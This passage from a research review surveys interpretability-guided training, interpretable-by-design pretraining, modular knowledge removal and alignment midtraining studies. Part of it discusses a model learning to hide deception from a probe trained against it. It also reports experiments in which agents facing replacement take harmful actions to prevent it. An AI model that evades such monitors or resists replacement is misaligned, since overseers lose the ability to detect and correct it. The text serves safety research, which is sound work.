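Chen and colleagues therefore start with a very small trial, in which they fine-tune on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. They then project each part's importance I forward from the original weights θ:

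$$I_{\text{final}} \approx I(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\bigr]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Δθ is the change in the weights during the trial, K is how many times farther the weights are expected to move in full training than in the trial, and S is the rate at which importance changes as the weights move. For example, if a part's importance is 2 now, the rate is 1 at the start and 3 at the projected end, and the distance between those points is 2, the estimate is 2 + ½(1 + 3) × 2 = 6. The method averages the estimates for ten values of K.

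The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy when they trained only the top 20% of the weights.

| How they chose the weights | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Importance in the untuned model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Importance after the small trial | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Projected importance | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On the logic task, choosing weights by their importance in the untuned model worked slightly worse than choosing them at random. The trial provided most of the gain in arithmetic, and projection mattered more as the problems became harder. However, training all the weights reached only 15.7% in arithmetic, which suggests the training settings suited partial tuning much better. The tasks also had very short answers, so the method may not work for an assistant's long responses.

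### Does training on a tool break it?

The main objection to these methods is that training against an interpretability tool can make the tool unreliable. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect deception and penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model could become honest, or it could keep deceiving and represent deception in a way the probe can't detect. The developer would see the same probe score in both cases. Some researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" and want to reserve these tools for auditing finished models.

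A critic in the discussion under Nanda's post adds that if training distorts a model's internals, auditors may have nothing left to check. If training on the model's outputs hides a problem, auditors can still look at its written reasoning and then at its internals, but there is no deeper level after that. The critic also expects companies to adopt any technique that seems useful unless someone has already shown that it hides problems.

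Goodfire accepts that simple versions of probe training fail in this way, but replies that better designs, such as the frozen copy, have kept working over billions of tokens of RL. It also suggests using different tools for training and testing. Tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, could guide training, while slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals, could audit the result. Goodfire acknowledges that this is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together.

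Nanda favours more research but doesn't assume either side's predictions are right. His open questions include whether a new probe, or another kind of tool, would still work after a model is trained against an old probe, and how much harder a probe is to fool when the model receives only its score and no gradient through it. He also says there is no lie detector he would trust yet, so the audit that critics want to protect is unproven.

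In the hallucination study, the reward probes still worked on the trained model, and so did the probes that detect false claims, whose scores training had not directly optimised. But these probes all concern factual accuracy, so the result provides little evidence about deception, where avoiding detection might benefit a model more.

### Old labels in a changing model

Even when training doesn't push the model to hide anything, a feature's meaning can drift as the network around it changes. If a feature labelled "flattery" comes to respond to politeness in general, reward shaping based on it would start to penalise politeness. Goodfire considers this kind of drift perhaps its hardest technical problem. Chopra's study of Gemma 3 suggests the concern is realistic, because ordinary fine-tuning changed many SAE features even where the activations looked almost the same.

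A frozen copy avoids drift because its features keep their old meaning, but it can evaluate text only with the concepts it had when the developers froze it. The same limitation affects any tool built before post-training. Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAE before DPO and used it both to predict changes and to measure them. If DPO had created a feature outside the SAE's dictionary, neither the predictions nor the measurements would have shown it directly, and R² could still have been 0.9. Such a tool could miss changes like the mechanism that lets some post-trained models detect injected concepts.

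Developers could retrain their tools during post-training to keep up with drift and find new features. This is fairly safe if they only use the tools to observe. If they also train the model against the tools, Nanda expects each update to add pressure towards representations that no probe can read. He would rather freeze the probe and hope that a fresh one still works at the end, but the developer would then be using old labels while new features might be forming.

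## Can interpretable structure be designed in during pretraining?

If most of a model's structure develops during pretraining, developers could choose its form at that stage instead of labeling features afterwards and hoping the labels stay accurate.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) argue for designing in interpretable structure during pretraining, which can shape representations as they form, whereas fine-tuning has to rearrange existing ones. They also point out that many networks with different internals predict text equally well. Ordinary training does not favour the interpretable ones, but a constraint might select one with little loss of predictive accuracy.

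A constraint meant to produce interpretable structure would have to apply early in pretraining, since most new features in Pythia began to form within the first 1% of the run. This is risky because developers must choose their concepts before they know what the model will learn, and correcting a mistake may take another pretraining run. By contrast, rerunning DPO on corrected preference data takes fairly little compute.

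### Predictions built from named concepts

Guide Labs tested the idea with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next token, and it works through text in blocks of 64 tokens.

A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, covering tone as well as subject matter. They then trained an annotator to label the whole training corpus. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people thought the concept names fitted each concept's typical words slightly better than names written by other people.

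In an ordinary model, the final activation h goes straight to the layer that scores each possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the named concepts, where k_i is the strength of concept i and K_i is its learned direction. The second covers concepts the model discovers on its own, which are about three times as numerous. The residual ε is what the two sums leave out. A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's vector, so it splits into the same three parts. A score of 10, for example, might include 7 points from named concepts, 2 from discovered ones and 1 from the residual.

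The split would be exact even with useless concepts, because the residual ε makes up any difference. Training therefore has to make the prediction depend on the concepts. Three extra loss terms train the model to detect the labelled concepts, capture the rest of h with discovered concepts, and keep the two groups from overlapping. Dropout also deletes part of the residual at random, so the model can't rely on it.

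All of this happens after the last layer, so the design gives the model readable features at the output but not readable circuits. The layers below are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand them.

### What the concepts cost

Steerling's base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it averages 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five comparable models. In relative terms, Steerling scores about 11% below the other models' mean before SFT and about 26% below it after.

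The other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so these gaps don't measure how much the concepts hurt performance. A fairer test compares models with and without the concept module on the same data. Madsen and colleagues did this for smaller models over a thousandfold range of compute, and found no sign that the module hurts performance more as scale increases. But the concept library stayed the same size throughout, making up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling. This put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the trend look better than it probably is.

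Removing the residual showed the tradeoff more clearly. The researchers tried this to force every prediction through the concepts, but the model became so much worse that they put the residual back.

### How the concepts changed from stage to stage

The table shows four measures of interpretability at the end of each training stage.

| Measure | Better if | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
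|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the prediction from concepts | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The constant detection error is weak evidence of accuracy. If a passage contains about 10 of 33,000 concepts, even a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.003. The share of the prediction that depends on concepts includes both named and discovered ones, so it doesn't show how much depends on concepts that had names from the start.

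Overlap rose by 85% in post-training. When the two groups carry the same information, dividing the credit between them is somewhat arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues suggest concepts may behave differently in conversations, where a user's message and the assistant's reply can differ more than neighbouring passages on a web page.

Post-training consisted only of SFT. The researchers labelled the SFT data with concepts too, and kept using the interpretability losses. The table therefore shows that developers can mostly maintain this structure if they keep training for it, but not whether it would survive ordinary SFT, let alone a long run of reinforcement learning (RL).

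Steering also needed its own training. At the end of pretraining, adding a concept's direction to the activations failed to activate about a third of the concepts at any strength. The model had learned those directions but had not been trained to respond when they were added. During midtraining, the researchers injected concepts and rewarded the model for expressing them. The average score for expressing the target concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Even a concept that developers build in and name may need this kind of training before they can use it to steer the model.

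### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made circuits easier to understand by training small models on Python code with few nonzero weights. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and the model had less room to spread a concept over many neurons.

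The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task when all other parts were frozen at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

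The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

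Predicting a circuit's mistakes is a harder test of whether people understand it. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the whole text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. The average shrinks as the text grows, so two opening brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar algorithm.

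The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Tuning alone would not close this gap, because chips are much better at multiplying full matrices than scattered weights. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

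Researchers have proposed using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The method worked less well in a second example.

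These models learned only to predict code. Fine-tuning them in the usual way would give almost every zero weight a small nonzero value, so developers would have to keep enforcing the limit on nonzero weights through post-training, much as Guide Labs kept its training losses in place.

### Choosing where knowledge goes

A developer may not need to understand a circuit to control it if all the knowledge on a topic sits in a known part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a way to arrange this by masking gradients during training to control which parts of the network each example can update. For example, text about viruses might update only one group of neurons.

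Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a method called GRAM, in work done at AE Studio with Anthropic. They add a few small modules to every MLP, one for each restricted topic. The output of the enlarged MLP is:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E_1 is the core MLP, which is always on (m_1 = 1). The others are the topic modules, which developers switch on or off by setting m_i to 1 or 0.

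During training on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Each update changes the module, but in the main experiment only half of the updates also changed the core. On general text, every update changes the core, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active so that the core works with or without it. Developers can later delete the virology module to remove the model's virology knowledge.

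The researchers compared GRAM with models trained on data with the restricted topics filtered out. A model's score on a topic is the fraction of training an ordinary model had completed when it predicted that topic equally well. In a small model trained on children's stories, deleting the module for stories about deadlines gave a score of 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without such stories. Neither score is close to zero, because most of what helps to predict a story about a deadline also helps with other stories. On the general stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and the filtered models 0.96.

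An 800-million-parameter model gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the topic. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, but a model that had learned everything and then been put through unlearning recovered almost completely. This is good evidence that the deleted module held knowledge the rest of the network lacked, and that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, like the wrappers Jain and colleagues found after light fine-tuning.

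A comparison with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights, makes the advantage of acting early less clear. The researchers trained a core model without the restricted data, then trained an adapter for each topic. In the main tests, this worked about as well as GRAM. Those results depended on keeping the restricted data out of the core model's training, but the restricted knowledge could be added later.

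GRAM did better than filtering or adapters when half of the data had no labels. Those methods train the core on unlabelled virology text. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM on unlabelled text with every module switched on, and the relevant module learned much more from it than the others did. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda, calls this effect absorption, where routing some of the data on a topic seems to localise the topic more generally. This is probably because the virology module already predicts virology text fairly well, which leaves the core with less error to learn from.

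GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the tests measured text prediction, not practical tasks, and it isn't yet clear how to instruction-tune such a model. Anthropic adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Developers know what each module is for because they chose its data, but they still can't tell how it works, because the modules are no easier to interpret than other MLPs.

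### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

The case for redesigning pretraining is weaker if ordinary training already produces readable parts. For years most researchers thought that single neurons, at least, were not readable. Anthropic (2023), for example, described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this are a main reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

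Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that describing a model's computation with MLP neurons requires no more active units than describing it with SAE features, and they use this to trace circuits without training a dictionary. The result doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, so the few neurons in a circuit could still be hard to interpret.

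If most neurons do turn out to be readable, that would also help researchers determine when structure forms. A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, so researchers can follow it from a base model to a chat model without matching features between dictionaries, though its meaning could still change.

A model can have readable neurons without having readable connections between them. In the study of individual weights, the ordinary models had far fewer weights that made sense on their own than the sparse ones did. Sparse training may therefore be more useful for understanding how parts interact than for finding the parts. Readable neurons also don't let developers decide in advance which concepts a model will have or where it will store them. Steerling and GRAM are meant to make that possible.

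### Does early shaping survive later training?

None of these designs has yet gone through the long RL runs that produce current reasoning models. The closest evidence comes from attempts to shape a model's behavior before post-training by adding documents about AI to its training text.

Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents in which AI systems behave well or badly to the pretraining data. After SFT and DPO, models trained on more documents about well-behaved AI were better aligned than models with post-training alone. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so the result is weak evidence for including them from the start.

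OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents with much heavier post-training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on as many about misaligned AI, and kept a third that saw neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

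On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions still differed in the expected order, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly behaved similarly. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither, so training on the subject may have mattered more than whether the AI in the documents was aligned. On agentic tests, the three versions had about the same average score.

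Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a much larger effect with a different kind of document, one that explains a model spec, the developer's statement of how the model should behave and why. In a toy experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same taste in cheese differently. One copy's documents attributed the taste to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy's output favored cheaper options in fields such as art and fashion, and the second's was more pro-American on political questions.

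They also tested agents that discover they are about to be replaced and have a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. Training on spec documents and then fine-tuning on good conversations reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without spec documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

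The two midtraining results are compatible. In the spec study, the later examples were consistent with the documents, so the documents only had to influence how the model generalised from those examples. OpenAI's later training was unrelated to the documents' subject, so it did nothing to reinforce their effect and had a long time to weaken it. The amount of training may also matter. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on up to 80,000 examples with written-out reasoning, models without the spec documents nearly caught up with those trained on them. They warn that the method might not scale to post-training with a lot of reasoning compute, although both versions scored so close to zero by then that the test could hardly detect a difference.

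All three studies test behaviour, not internal structure. When an effect disappears after RL, RL may have erased whatever structure training on the documents produced, or left it in place with nothing to trigger it. Researchers could investigate this in OpenAI's three versions by looking for an activation direction that separates the aligned and misaligned versions before RL. They could then test whether, after RL, the direction can still be read and steering with it still changes behaviour. If both are true, a prompt or a little more training might restore the effect of either the aligned or the misaligned documents.
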